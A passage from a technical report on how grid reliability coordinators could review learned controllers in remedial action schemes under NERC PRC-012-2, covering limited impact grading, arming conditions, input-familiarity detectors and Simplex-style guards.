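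The one-in-1,000 figure holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the tests, and this is the weakest part of the argument. Lines tend to fail in storms, when other lines nearby may already be out and communication channels may be noisy. If the reviewer drew the 3,000 cases mostly from ordinary days, the result would reveal little about the days when the controller is most likely to have to act. More tests of the same kind would lower the figure without fixing this problem.

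The reviewer could respond by adding a separate batch of storm cases, including missing and late readings, and judging the results on that batch alone. Or the owner could leave the claim as it is and add a guard that hands control to the written table whenever readings are missing or late. The table needs only the state of two lines and four units, which the plant can detect on site. For those cases, the reviewer would again be checking the table's twenty cells.

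### Interactions with other schemes

A scheme can work correctly by itself and still interfere with other equipment on the grid. NERC gives the example of a scheme that reconfigures the grid and so changes how much current flows during a short circuit. Relays that use the size of that current to detect faults may then respond incorrectly. Attachment 1 therefore calls for an evaluation showing that the scheme's settings and operation avoid adverse interactions.

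When logic is fixed, a reviewer can find many conflicts by reading the settings. For example, line C, further into the grid, might also overload when line A fails, and a nearby scheme might shed load if the overload lasts three seconds. The plant's written scheme trips its units within a fifth of a second. If studies show that this relieves line C, a reviewer can compare the two times and conclude that the nearby scheme won't act.

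The learned controller has no fixed time setting. It might trip at once in one state and ramp for several seconds in another. The voltages it measures at nearby substations change whenever a neighbouring scheme acts, so the controller and the scheme can trigger each other. The reviewer has to run both in one simulation, using the real software of each, from many starting conditions.

The case for joint simulation is stronger when two controllers are learned. Suppose that line C has a limit of 600 MW and carries 540 MW, and that a second plant has a controller trained like the first. Each controller detects 60 MW of spare capacity and raises its plant's output by that amount. The flow rises to 660 MW, so each cuts 60 MW, and the flow returns to 540 MW. The cycle can repeat indefinitely. Each controller would have passed its own tests, because in training the other plant's output stayed fixed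 and the extra 60 MW brought the line exactly to its limit.

The owners of the two plants may be competitors unwilling to exchange their networks. The Reliability Coordinator could ask both for copies, which is another reason to keep the review with a body that sees the whole area. The Coordinator would also have to rerun the joint tests whenever another learned controller joined the same part of the grid.

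### Guidance from aviation and the power industry

Aviation regulators are further along with this problem. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by the human role, from Level 0, which only gathers and analyses information, to Level 3, which operates with little or no human intervention in real time. The learned plant controller would be at Level 3. EASA published guidance on Levels 1 and 2 in March 2024 (EASA, 2026). It proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and in June 2026 it released for comment a proposed new issue of the guidance, which it says adds reinforcement learning and explores Level 3. Because these newer documents are only proposals, a grid reviewer can take good questions from them but not a settled test for approval.

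EASA suggests that authorities ask early where the system's intended domain ends, whether the evidence covers abnormal and borderline conditions, and how the developer chose the data. It also recommends informal technical talks before an application. Grid reviewers could hold such talks now, since R1 sets no limit on how early an owner may approach the coordinator. Early talks would help because a reward is easier to change before training than afterwards.

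EASA also bases the amount of scrutiny on how far people rely on the output. An AI tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. By that principle, a model that suggests an arming level for an engineer to recalculate would need much less review than one that sets the level directly.

The power industry's main effort is SAFERai.power, run by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). EPRI announced it on 6 August 2026, according to the American Public Power Association. T&D World lists NERC among the founding members, along with the grid operators MISO and PJM, which are both Reliability Coordinators. EPRI's *SAFERai.power* page describes a planned "AI System Risk File", a minimum package of evidence on an AI system's purpose, data, limits, human oversight, test results, monitoring and incidents. The file would also state what should prompt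 a new assessment.

The project separates the supplier's evidence from the utility's, because a sound product can still be unsafe in a particular installation. For the plant, the developer would document how it trained and tested the network, and the owner would document which breakers the network can open, how old its readings are and who can switch it off. EPRI also plans stronger safeguards for systems with more autonomy and access to equipment, in categories ranging from advisory use to "exceptional autonomous use".

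SAFERai.power is voluntary, and members pay between $15,000 and $40,000 a year and contribute about 80 hours of expert time. EPRI plans to publish templates for safety and reliability cases 13 to 18 months into the work and the full toolkit in 2028. It says the project will map to several existing frameworks, including the EU AI Act and NERC's cybersecurity standards, but it does not list PRC-012-2. NERC and two coordinators are already taking part, so someone could usefully propose a version of the risk file that follows Attachment 1.

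### Does the reviewer have the skills and the models?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that coordinators can carry out the review. NERC recommends five fields of expertise for a review panel, and machine learning is not among them. NERC also states that it does not expect a coordinator to have abilities beyond those its registration implies. Four months is a short time to learn a new discipline and test a network.

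Outside help can partly solve this problem. NERC's April 2015 draft of the standard would have let the coordinator appoint a third party to carry out the whole review. The adopted version still allows outside advisers, so a university group or testing laboratory could test the controller for the coordinator. But specialists in learned grid control are scarce, and many may have worked with the developers. The coordinator would need to ask about those ties to avoid bringing back the conflict of interest that NERC wanted to prevent.

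The lack of an independent model is a harder problem. Planning Coordinators already simulate the connected grid for their five-yearly evaluations, so a reviewer could start from their models. But if the developer built the training simulator from the same regional data, the two would share some errors. A planning model may also leave out late readings and noisy channels, which matter a great deal to a controller that reads 200 measurements a second.

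The review can also become less independent as it proceeds. When a controller fails a test, its developer will want the details to retrain it. If the reviewer hands over every failed case, the next version may learn those cases without improving on similar ones. The reviewer should therefore withhold some cases and draw new ones for each resubmission.

A coordinator could probably manage such a review with modest outside help if only the arming level is learned and the trigger and table are still written. If a network chooses the actions, the coordinator would need a separate simulator and people who can run the network on it. A coordinator that has neither should leave the issue open under R3, which keeps the controller out of service.

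## Can a learned controller be graded by the harm its failure could do?

Testing a learned controller on a separate simulator takes time and scarce expertise, so requiring the full test would be wasteful when the controller's worst mistake would barely disturb the grid. PRC-012-2 already has a lighter grade, the limited impact designation, for schemes that can do little harm. The designation depends on what a scheme can do to the grid rather than on how it decides, so a reviewer can apply it to a learned controller if someone has limited the actions the controller can take.

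### The limited impact designation

A scheme has limited impact if neither its inadvertent operation nor its failure to operate can cause or contribute to any of six harms on the BES. These are cascading outages, uncontrolled separation of the grid into pieces, generators losing step (angular instability), voltage instability, voltage collapse, and oscillations that do not die away acceptably. The owner proposes the designation and justifies it with studies, but under NERC's rules the Reliability Coordinator decides.

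The limited impact designation exempts a scheme from two requirements about single faulty parts, because NERC's drafters thought compliance would complicate the design for little benefit. In an ordinary scheme, if one malfunctioning part causes a false operation, the grid must stay stable, without cascading, and keep line flows and voltages within limits. If one part fails when the scheme should act, the grid must still perform as well as the planning rules require for that event. The owner of a limited impact scheme can also wait twelve years between functional tests instead of six. The outside review and the analysis of each operation still apply. Every five years the Planning Coordinator checks whether the designation is still justified, since changes to the grid can make a harmless scheme harmful.

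One of NERC's examples, a scheme that drops generation or load to relieve an overloaded line, closely resembles the four-unit plant. The owner has to show that the grid can lose that much generation or load when no line has failed, and that if the scheme does nothing, the overload will do no harm outside a contained area identified by studies.

Suppose studies find that the grid around the plant can safely withstand a sudden loss of 500 MW, but that losing 800 MW would cause voltage collapse. The written scheme's worst false trip removes 400 MW, which the grid can tolerate. If the scheme fails to act, line B has to carry 800 MW. Suppose it can carry that much for several minutes, long enough for an operator to reduce the plant's output by hand. Given these findings, the coordinator could designate the written scheme as limited impact.

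### Older regional classes

According to WECC's *Procedure and Information Required for RAS Assessment*, the western region sorted schemes into classes before PRC-012-2 to decide how closely to review each one. One class was the Local Area Protection Scheme. In the definition NERC reproduces, this is a scheme whose failure to operate would not violate WECC's performance criteria or cause the loss of 300 MW or more of load or 1,000 MW or more of generation.

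The Northeast Power Coordinating Council had a similar class, Type III, for schemes whose misoperation or failure to operate would have no significant adverse impact outside the local area. Significant impacts included instability, unacceptable loss of load, and voltages or line loadings beyond emergency limits. The local area was an electrically confined part of the grid, which could span a large geographic area where the network was sparse.

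The western class sets convenient megawatt limits but covers only failure to operate. Type III also covers wrong actions, without setting a megawatt limit. For a learned controller, false trips matter at least as much as missed ones, so the western limits are useful here only for comparison.

Schemes already in either class became limited impact schemes when PRC-012-2 took effect. CAISO's *PRC-012 Remedial Action Schemes* (2024), the procedure that California's grid operator uses as a Reliability Coordinator, still recognises the western class for this purpose. A new controller cannot qualify that way, since only the Reliability Coordinator can now grant the designation. PRC-012-2 moved the authority to review western schemes from WECC to the coordinator, as WECC's *Western Interconnection RAS Review* explains.

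### FERC's questions about limited impact

When FERC proposed to approve PRC-012-2 in January 2017, it wanted to be sure that the new "limited impact" designation would not weaken a separate planning standard, TPL-001-4. That standard specifies how the grid must perform after various contingencies. For some of them, it allows the loss of no more than 75 MW of customer load beyond what the failed equipment itself disconnects. In its Federal Register notice, FERC asked how the regions ensured that schemes in the two older classes met the planning standard, and whether NERC should define "limited impact" in its glossary.

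In Order No. 837, FERC clarified that the designation does not exempt anyone from the planning standard, including its 75 MW limit. FERC did not require a glossary definition of the term because schemes vary widely and only PRC-012-2 uses it.

The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency in the Northwest, had proposed limiting the term to schemes that affect only a local area "defined by the RAS-entity" and have no effect on neighbouring companies' parts of the BES. That test would have been easier to apply, but the owner would have drawn the boundary used to grade its own scheme. Without that test, the coordinator has to judge each case from the studies. This approach can accommodate unusual controllers, but two coordinators might grade the same one differently.

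A group of grid operators also asked FERC to confirm that planners may assume every scheme operates as designed, but FERC declined to interpret the planning standard on that point. The assumption is much safer for a scheme that follows a table of twenty cases than for a trained network, and a limited impact grade does not make the assumption safer.

### Limiting what the controller can do

A scheme qualifies as limited impact only if it *cannot* cause the listed harms. Tests of a trained network cannot establish that, because they leave some states untried. A reviewer grading the controller should therefore assume it will take the worst available action at the worst moment, and work out the consequences.

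NERC's notes suggest starting with the case in which every programmed action occurs, since this is often the worst inadvertent operation. For the learned controller, that means tripping all four units, and the surrounding grid cannot withstand losing their 800 MW. The controller would therefore fail to qualify even if it made better decisions than the written scheme every day.

Wiring the trip output to units 1 and 2 alone brings the worst false trip back to 400 MW, but the owner also needs a separate limiter on how far the controller can ramp down units 3 and 4. If the controller can lower each of those units by at most 50 MW, the total possible loss is 500 MW, the most the grid can tolerate.

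These limits have to be outside the network. Penalizing trips of units 3 and 4 in the reward would make those trips less likely, but the network could still order them. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) likewise recommend engineering controls that keep an AI system within safe operating limits.

The limits make the controller more secure but less dependable. With line A out, it can cut the plant's output from 800 MW to 300 MW, but no lower. If trouble elsewhere reduced the safe flow on line B to 250 MW, the controller could not remove the whole overload.

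Limiting the actions doesn't address a failure to operate. An idle learned controller leaves 800 MW on line B, as an idle written scheme does, so that part of the grade is unchanged. But the grade relied on an operator reducing output by hand. A written scheme that had failed to act would not interfere, whereas a learned controller might raise the units' output as fast as the operator lowered it, so the operator needs a way to disconnect the controller first. Stewart and colleagues treat a manual override as a minimum for every AI system on the grid.

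### Searching for the worst sequence

The written scheme acts once after a line fails, whereas the learned controller can act every second, and a series of small actions may do harm that none of them would do alone. The reviewer therefore has to look for the worst sequence of actions as well as the worst single action.

Even with the limits in place, the controller can choose from 144 combinations of actions each second: four options for each of units 1 and 2, and three for each of units 3 and 4, which it cannot trip. That makes more than 10²¹ possible sequences in ten seconds. Nobody can simulate them all, but many leave the plant in the same state. For example, tripping unit 1 and then unit 2 has the same result as tripping them in the opposite order.

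A worst-case search takes advantage of this. The engineer chooses the starting conditions, lists the actions that the limits allow, and chooses a measure of harm, such as the generation lost or the highest line loading. The search does not use the trained network, because it has to cover anything the network might do. Suppose the controller changes a unit's output in steps of 10 MW. Units 1 and 2 can each be tripped or running at one of 20 levels up to 200 MW, while units 3 and 4 can each be at one of six levels from 150 to 200 MW. That gives 21 × 21 × 6 × 6 = 15,876 combinations. Trying each of the 144 actions once from each combination takes about 2.3 million simulations for each starting condition of the wider grid, which is feasible.

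Each simulation has to follow events beyond the first overload. Rangarajan and Roald (2023), in *Optimal Design and Cascading Failure Evaluation of Remedial Action Schemes*, built a simulator that does this for written schemes. It removes one line and checks whether the grid has broken apart, defined as having at least 10% of its nodes cut off from the largest remaining piece. If a monitored line is overloaded, the simulator trips the generators the scheme specifies. It then rebalances generation and load in each piece of the grid. To use the simulator in a search, an engineer would replace the scheme's single planned action with each of the controller's possible actions.

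This simulator could test for overload cascades and separation, but not for the other four harms in the limited impact definition. It uses DC power flow, a simplified calculation that leaves out voltage changes and assumes the grid settles after every event. Rangarajan and Roald consider it accurate for the early stages of a cascade but not for voltage collapse or generators losing step.

The same assumption makes the count of 15,876 combinations too small for fast problems. If the grid is still swinging from the last action, two moments with identical unit outputs are not the same state. Suppose the controller repeatedly raises all four units by 10 MW in one second and lowers them in the next, so that the plant's output rises and falls every two seconds. Distant groups of generators can naturally swing against each other at about that rate, and well-timed 40 MW changes could build up a large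 oscillation. To find this failure, the search would have to track the speed and angle of every important generator, which makes the number of states unmanageable.

An engineer can still search some of the possible action sequences, for example by training a second agent in the simulator with a reward for causing damage. If the agent finds a sequence that leads to collapse, the controller does not qualify. Finding none does not prove that the controller cannot cause a collapse, because the agent may have missed a worse sequence.

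Making the search smaller is usually better. A guard could require 30 seconds between a rise and a fall in output, which would rule out the two-second oscillation. It could also lock the controller after its first trip until an operator resets it. The reviewer would then have far fewer sequences to study, but the locked controller could not respond to a second line failure.

### The same network at three plants

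Suppose three power plants install the same trained network, and the wiring at each plant limits false trips to 400 MW. A coordinator studies each plant alone and grants all three the limited impact designation. A disturbance then changes voltages across the region in a way that the training never covered. All three networks misclassify it and each trips two units, so the grid loses 1,200 MW.

This loss is more than the western threshold of 1,000 MW, although that threshold was written for schemes that fail to operate. Whether the loss would cause real harm depends on the grid, and studies of a 400 MW loss at each plant would not determine that.

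Shared errors make such an event far more likely than one would estimate from any one plant's record. If each network tripped falsely on one day in 1,000 and the errors were independent, all three would do so on the same day about once in a billion days. If the errors always had the same cause, all three would trip falsely together once in 1,000 days.

Written schemes can share faults too, for instance when several plants use the same faulty relay model. But the written scheme here trips only when it detects the loss of a local line, so one regional disturbance is less likely to set off all three. The learned controllers also read voltages at nearby substations, so a regional disturbance can reach all the controllers at once. Stewart and colleagues list synchronised responses among the risks of autonomous grid control but do not estimate how likely or large they would be.

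The definition of limited impact can cover this case, because it addresses schemes that "contribute to" a harm. But the coordinator has to know that the three plants share a neural network, and the database that NERC requires doesn't record a scheme's software. It records each scheme's owner, purpose, actions and limited impact status. Coordinators should add the network's digital fingerprint and its developer's name. They could then grade all sites with the same network as a group, based on the total loss those sites could cause.

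If the group fails, the owners could install different networks, though networks trained on the same simulator might still make the same mistakes. A guard at each plant would be more reliable. If it blocked every trip until the plant's own breaker contacts showed that line A or line B had opened, the regional disturbance alone could not trip any units.

### Grading by use or autonomy

Other approaches start from factors other than the size of the possible loss. EPRI plans to set tiers based partly on a system's autonomy and access to equipment, and the EU's AI Act classifies a system partly by its intended use.

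Stewart and colleagues also grade by use, although they call their method a consequence assessment. They considered how ten kinds of attack or corruption, from false sensor data to tampered weights, might affect each of a set of grid applications. They then ranked the results by criteria such as the size and length of an outage, danger to people, cost, loss of private data and damage to reputation. Predictive maintenance ranked lowest and autonomous grid control highest, with fault location in between. The four researchers based these rankings on their own judgement, not on measurements.

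The four-unit plant's controller would fall into the highest category whether it could trip 800 MW or 400 MW. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the true severity depends on how a utility deploys the system, but a ranking by use does not drop when an owner adds a limit. Such a ranking is more useful for deciding which projects to examine first, and it covers harms to privacy and safety that the limited impact test leaves out.

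They also recommend human supervision for high-impact actions, such as operating a transmission breaker. That works for slow problems, but it cannot work for a controller that has to act within a second, which needs a wired limit instead. Autonomy can also be a poor guide to potential harm. If a busy operator accepts a bad proposal, an advisory tool that suggests a new layout for a whole region may do more damage than a closed-loop controller that can trip only one small generator.

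### Evidence still needed after grading

A limited impact grade means the grid could survive the controller's mistakes, but it does not measure how often the controller will make them. If the plant's network tripped 400 MW by mistake every week, it could keep its grade, but no coordinator should approve it.

The grade can help a coordinator decide how much evidence to demand. The coordinator might require 3,000 failure-free tests for a controller that could cause a regional collapse, as in the plant's safety case. It might accept 300 for a limited impact controller, though at the same level of confidence these would support only a failure rate below one in 100. PRC-012-2 does not adjust the evidence in this way. Its exemptions concern faulty parts and the time between functional tests, but a trained network can make a bad decision when every part is working. The coordinator would have to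 set the number of tests itself, using its power to ask for information beyond the checklist.

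## Can arming conditions be written for a learned controller?

Limits on a controller's actions cap the harm from a false trip, while arming limits the hours in which a false trip can happen. The four-unit plant's written scheme arms only above 500 MW, so below that level it trips nothing, even if a faulty contact wrongly shows that line A has opened. The learned controller chooses an action every second of the year, so in effect it is always armed.

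The owner of a learned controller could add fixed logic that connects its trip output only above 500 MW. This would achieve less than it does for the written scheme, because the written scheme still needs a trigger once it is armed, while the learned controller could trip a unit at any time while armed.

### What arming does

With arming conditions, people also know in advance when to expect action. In its notes on PRC-012-2, NERC counts an action as false if the scheme takes it when the appropriate arming conditions are not met. If the written scheme trips a unit at 450 MW, an engineer only has to compare the plant's output with the arming level to classify the trip as an inadvertent operation.

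An operator can arm a scheme by hand, for example before a planned line outage. This lets the operator use judgement about unusual conditions, but the operator may forget or be too slow. With manual arming, "armed" and "in service" may mean the same thing. An automatically armed scheme compares measurements with a set level, so it can be in service all year and armed for only a few hundred hours.

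For the reviewer's two checks on arming, the owner has to describe the conditions that should arm the scheme, or state that it needs none. Automatic arming also falls under the rule on single failed parts, unless the scheme has limited impact. If the plant's only power meter stuck at zero, for example, the scheme would stay unarmed at 800 MW. (Lowering an arming level from 500 to 450 MW, with no other change, needs no new review.)

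The owner of the learned controller could therefore write that it needs no arming conditions, and the form would be complete.

### Counting the chances to be wrong

A controller that decides once a second makes about 31.5 million decisions a year. The expected number of false actions is:

false actions a year = decisions a year × share of time armed × chance of a false action per decision

If a controller has a one-in-a-million chance of acting falsely in each second it is armed, it takes about 32 false actions a year when always armed and about 1.6 when armed 5% of the time.

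Even 1.6 false actions are too many for a plant that could drop 400 MW each time. At 5% arming, the chance of a false action must be about one in 16 million per armed decision to limit them to one in ten years. A reviewer who wanted 95% confidence in that figure would need about 47 million armed test decisions without a false action, which is as many as the plant would make in 30 years. Without arming, the reviewer would need 20 times as many.

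The calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly over time. But the armed hours are the hours of heavy flow, when readings may be less reliable and the network may have had less training. If half of the 32 errors fell in the armed 5% of the year, arming would leave about 16 false actions, ten times the first estimate.

Errors may also come in runs. Measurements change little from one second to the next, so a frozen network that errs now will probably err again a second later. The 32 errors might all fall within about half a minute. That would mean fewer incidents, but the correlation between seconds also weakens the test evidence, because 47 million consecutive seconds contain far fewer than 47 million independent trials.

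### An operating envelope

The nearest equivalent to an arming level is an operating envelope, a written set of grid conditions in which the learned controller may act. For the plant, it might require output above 500 MW, nearby voltages within 5% of normal, no outages in the surrounding grid except those on a list, and readings no more than a second old. Fixed logic would check each condition and disconnect the controller if any condition was not met. A reviewer could read and test that logic as easily as the 500 MW level.

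The limits should match the conditions the developer used in training and testing. In *Real-time Security Margin Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hagmar, Eriksson and Tuan trained an agent on a simulated grid to keep a safe distance from voltage collapse. For each starting condition, they set each load separately to between 95% and 105% of its normal value and disconnected either one of three lines or none. The limits for this agent would allow loads within 5% of normal and an outage of at most one of those three lines. Hagmar and colleagues note that a real application should train on every change in grid layout that matters for stability.

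An envelope that only limits each input separately has a serious gap because it ignores combinations. When 20 equal loads vary independently, their rises and falls mostly cancel, so the total would seldom move more than about 1.3% from normal. A cold evening could raise all 20 by 4%, leaving every load within its limit but the grid in a state very unlike the starting conditions used in training. The owner could add a limit on total load, but someone has to think of it first, and 499 inputs form more than 124,000 pairs to consider.

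The timing of the voltage check also matters. If the loss of line A pulls nearby voltages down by 10%, a 5% voltage limit would disconnect the learned controller just when it should act. The fixed logic should therefore check the voltages before the event and keep the controller connected for a few seconds afterwards.

*Data-driven Under Frequency Load Shedding Using Reinforcement Learning*, by Justin and Paternain (2024), includes an arming condition for a learned controller. Their agent sheds load to stop a fall in frequency on a simulated 68-node grid. Before the agent acts, a check simulates a set of contingencies to determine whether frequency would stay between 59.5 and 60.5 Hz. If not, the agent sheds 5% of the load at the places it selects, and the check runs again.

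A reviewer could approve that check as a written arming condition. But the simulations are slow, so Justin and Paternain replace them with a trained classifier, which cuts training time by more than 90%. The frequency limits are still written down, but a second network now classifies whether the grid meets them. Justin and Paternain also set the required share of safe outcomes below 100%, which they consider too ambitious. That may be reasonable for training an agent, but a reviewer would want fixed logic to handle the unsafe outcomes.

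### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can catch combinations that an envelope misses. It compares each new set of readings with the training data and disarms the network if the difference is too large. One common measure is:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of current readings, μ is the list of their averages in training, and Σ is a table of how the readings vary together. The distance d is large when the readings depart from their usual relationship to each other, even if each is ordinary by itself.

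Suppose that in training, with both of the plant's lines in service, each line carries 300 MW on average with a standard deviation of 50 MW, and the two flows have a correlation of 0.99. If both lines now carry 220 MW, d is about 1.6, which is unremarkable. If line A carries 220 MW and line B carries 380 MW, d is about 23. Every flow in both cases is 80 MW from the average, but in the second case the lines no longer share the load almost equally, as they did in training. A meter may have failed, or someone may have changed the grid nearby.

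The owner has to choose the distance at which the network disarms. A threshold that 1% of ordinary readings exceed would disarm it for about four of its 438 armed hours a year. That is tolerable if those hours are scattered, but not if they all fall during storms.

A line failure also makes readings unusual. A detector fitted only to normal days would disarm the network in every real emergency, so the developer has to include simulated failures in the data. However, the detector will reject fewer unusual readings as the data include more kinds of disturbance.

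A familiar input does not guarantee a good action either, because the distance measures how close a reading is to the training data, not whether the network learned the right response there. Hagmar and colleagues tested their agent with measurement errors and with system conditions that it had not met in training. It performed well in most scenarios, which is a weak basis for letting a controller act by itself. They concluded that training with measurement errors would make the agent more robust.

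A stronger approach is to check every output, whether or not the input looks familiar. In *Data-driven methods for real-time dynamic stability assessment and control*, Hagmar (2022) uses a neural network to estimate how far a grid is from instability, then validates the estimate with a full simulation because networks can be inconsistent in new conditions. The combination still cut computing time by about 70% on the test system. This suits an estimate that operators use to plan ahead, but at the plant the simulation would have to finish within a second.

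### A guard that can take over

A guard can arm the network, limit its actions, or override it. The usual design for overriding is Simplex, in which a decision module switches between an advanced controller that performs well but has no safety proof and a simpler baseline controller that engineers trust.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applies this to voltage control in a microgrid, a small local grid that can run by itself. The advanced controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The baseline is a droop controller, a traditional rule that adjusts voltage and frequency in proportion to changes in power.

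Their proof uses a barrier certificate, a function h of the system's state that is negative in every unsafe state. If h is positive and the baseline is in control, h can never fall below zero, so the system stays safe. The decision module has to switch while h is still positive. In each control period it predicts h one step ahead, assuming that the network's proposed action u goes through, and hands control to the baseline if:

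ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0

The predicted value is ĥ, and λ is the largest possible prediction error. The module also switches if the state is so close to its operating limits that the error bound might not hold. It returns control to the network once h is large enough to stay positive for several more steps at its current rate of change.

Damare and colleagues report that the microgrid stayed safe on an industry-standard real-time simulator even when they attacked the neural network, and that the switching rule was not overly cautious. The reviewer would not need to understand the network. But the proof depends on an accurate model of the equipment, and their microgrids had at most three energy sources. Their work does not include a comparable proof for a regional transmission grid.

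Two variants relax parts of the design. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof of the baseline with checks during operation, which could help where a proof can't be obtained. They demonstrated it on groups of robots and simulated F-16 aircraft. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note that the baseline in the traditional design keeps control permanently after a switch. Their version lets the network take back control and retrains it in service. A grid owner could let the network take back control without retraining it, since retraining would change the network that the coordinator had approved.

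At the plant, the twenty-case table could be the baseline. Suppose line B can stand an overload for five seconds and the table needs a fifth of a second to trip a unit. The guard can then give the network a little over four seconds to solve the problem its own way. If line A fails at 600 MW, the network can lower each of the three running units by 10 MW a second and reach 500 MW in the fourth second. The guard does nothing, and no unit trips. (That is a fast ramp for a large unit, and a slower one would leave the network less to do.)

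Suppose line A fails when the plant is producing 800 MW, and the network mistakenly ramps the units down without tripping any. After four seconds the four units produce 640 MW, and the guard switches control to the table. The table's entry for four running units is "trip two", which leaves 320 MW. This keeps line B safe but puts the plant below its required minimum of 400 MW. Tripping one unit would have left 480 MW, which is within line B's rating. The table's entry is wrong here because it assumes that each unit produces 200 MW, when the network has ramped them down to 160 MW. The reviewer therefore has to check the baseline from every state in which the network might leave the plant, and the owner should rewrite the table in megawatts.

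### A shield on a simulated transmission grid

The most recent of these experiments uses a simpler guard. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, trained agents in Grid2Op on a 14-node grid. Before each action, a "shield" simulates the grid one step ahead. If any line would exceed its limit, the shield substitutes an action from a small prepared set, changing the agent's proposed action as little as possible. Each run lasts up to 200 steps and ends early if overloads collapse the grid.

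Over 30 runs without added disturbances, Malik compared a trained agent with and without the shield, and random actions with the shield:

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent, no shield | 164.3 | 92% |
| Trained agent with shield | 187.6 | 89% |
| Random actions with shield | 102.1 | 96% |

In 20 further runs, Malik forced a line out of service. The unshielded agent failed within 50 steps on average. It survived longer with a shield, but the shield often overrode its actions. A two-level agent, which proposes broad goals for a separate layer to carry out, lasted the full 200 steps when shielded, with few interventions.

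The results favour combining learning with a guard, since the shielded agent outlasted both alternatives. But Malik describes safety as an invariant that the shield enforces whatever the agent proposes, and the figures do not support that. An average of 187.6 steps means that some shielded runs ended early, and runs with random actions lasted barely half as long under the same kind of protection. A likely reason is that the shield checks only one step ahead, so it can accept an action that is harmless now but leaves no good option later. Damare and colleagues' rule avoids this by checking whether the baseline could still recover.

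The evidence is also limited because there were few runs and the shield made its predictions with the same simulator that served as the grid, so the runs barely tested how it performs when its model is wrong.

### Learning the arming level instead

An owner can reverse the arrangement, so that fixed logic chooses the action and a learned model sets the level at which the scheme arms. *Adaptive RAS/SPS System Settings for Improving Grid Reliability and Asset Utilization* (Fan, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-documented case, the scheme at the Jim Bridger power plant in Wyoming. The transmission path west of the plant can carry 2,400 MW with the scheme in operation, but the plant must cut its output to 1,300 MW without it.

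The scheme's existing arming logic identifies which of more than 600 states the grid is in, looks up a set of coefficients for that state and uses them to calculate an arming level for each of more than 30 contingencies. Engineers had tuned the coefficients by hand, and Fan and colleagues call the resulting design very conservative. They estimate the combined benefit of better settings at several hundred thousand dollars a year, mostly because restoring generation after an unnecessary trip is expensive.

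A team at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) built a tool to derive the coefficients from simulations. The tool generated more than 11,500 variants of one planning case and matched them to a year of real measurements, which gave 295 realistic starting points. It raised the flow on the path in 20 MW steps from each starting point, and dynamic simulations showed how far the flow could rise before a contingency pushed voltages outside the western grid's criteria.

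Only 116 of the 295 sequences would run in the dynamic simulator, partly because some of the equipment models were wrong or out of date. With so few examples, ordinary linear regression predicted the limit better than a neural network did. The result is a formula that anyone can read:

arming level = c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …

Each x is a measurement, such as the flow on a nearby path, and each c is a fitted coefficient. A reviewer who knows the range of every measurement can calculate the highest and lowest levels the formula could produce. A guard can then keep the level within the range the grid studies covered.

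The formula is clear, but its validation was weak. Fan and colleagues compared predictions with simulated limits for 12 randomly chosen samples. Even if all 12 had been acceptable, a reviewer could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 22% of predictions were unacceptable. If the 179 sequences that failed to run had something in common, such as one badly modelled generator, the formula might be wrong in those conditions. The team relied on simulation because nobody could test new settings online without a second, separate scheme. PNNL patented the tool in June 2021 and describes it as demonstrated in real-world use-case analysis with the utilities PacifiCorp and Idaho Power, which is not the same as setting the levels in a live scheme.

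Hydro-Québec had earlier used a similar approach to decide how many generators to trip. In *Operation rules determined by risk analysis for special protection systems at Hydro-Québec*, Huang, Vanier and colleagues (2004) fitted decision trees to a database for the scheme at the Churchill Falls hydroelectric plant. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on measurements, such as whether a flow exceeds a certain level. The trees identified the most important measurements and gave settings that tripped fewer generators with the same security coverage. The utility's engineers based new operating rules on them.

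In both projects, the learning ends before the review begins. The coordinator receives a formula or a set of rules and can check them much as it checks any written scheme, although it should also ask about the data behind them. If software recalculated the coefficients every hour, nobody could review each new value, so the coordinator would have to approve the method and a permitted range.

### How much a strict guard leaves to the network

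If a guard is strict enough for a coordinator to certify by itself, the network may have little left to contribute. Malik's one-step rule, applied to the plant with one-second steps, is an example. After line A fails at 600 MW, a second of ramping brings the flow on line B down to 570 MW, which is still over the limit. The shield would reject the ramp and allow only a trip, so the trained network would only reproduce the table.

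The Simplex guard with its four-second allowance does better, because it lets the network keep 500 MW where the table keeps 400 MW. But the network keeps that extra 100 MW only after a line failure at high output. If there are two such failures a year and operators need an hour to readjust the grid after each, the network saves 200 MWh a year. At an assumed $50 per MWh, that is worth $10,000, which would hardly pay for the review.

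Malik's shield improved the agent's performance but was too loose to certify alone, so those results do not answer the objection. Damare and colleagues' results answer it better because their guard is backed by a proof and still leaves the network in control much of the time. The network can also improve voltages continuously instead of waiting for a rare failure. A learned controller with a strict guard is therefore easiest to justify in continuous regulation, but the definition of a remedial action scheme excludes several controls of that kind, so they would never come up for this review.

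## What can replace checking every case in the logic?

A guard limits what a learned controller can do, but a reviewer still needs evidence of what the network will do within those limits. An engineer can check the four-unit plant's written scheme by trying every case, but nobody can do this for a network that reads 200 measurements. A mathematical proof can cover all the states at once, but only for fairly simple properties. Statistical testing can estimate how often the controller fails, and the estimate applies only to conditions like those in the tests.

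### The functional test

R8 requires a functional test every six years (twelve for a limited impact scheme). The test can reveal latent failures, such as a corroded contact that nobody would otherwise notice until the scheme had to act. R8 is the only one of the nine requirements that NERC gives a "high" violation risk factor.

The engineer works out the right response to a known state, then puts the scheme into that state. The scheme passes if it detects the state and takes the expected action within the expected time, using the settings and logic that are in service. If part of it fails, the owner has to report the degraded scheme to the transmission operator in real time.

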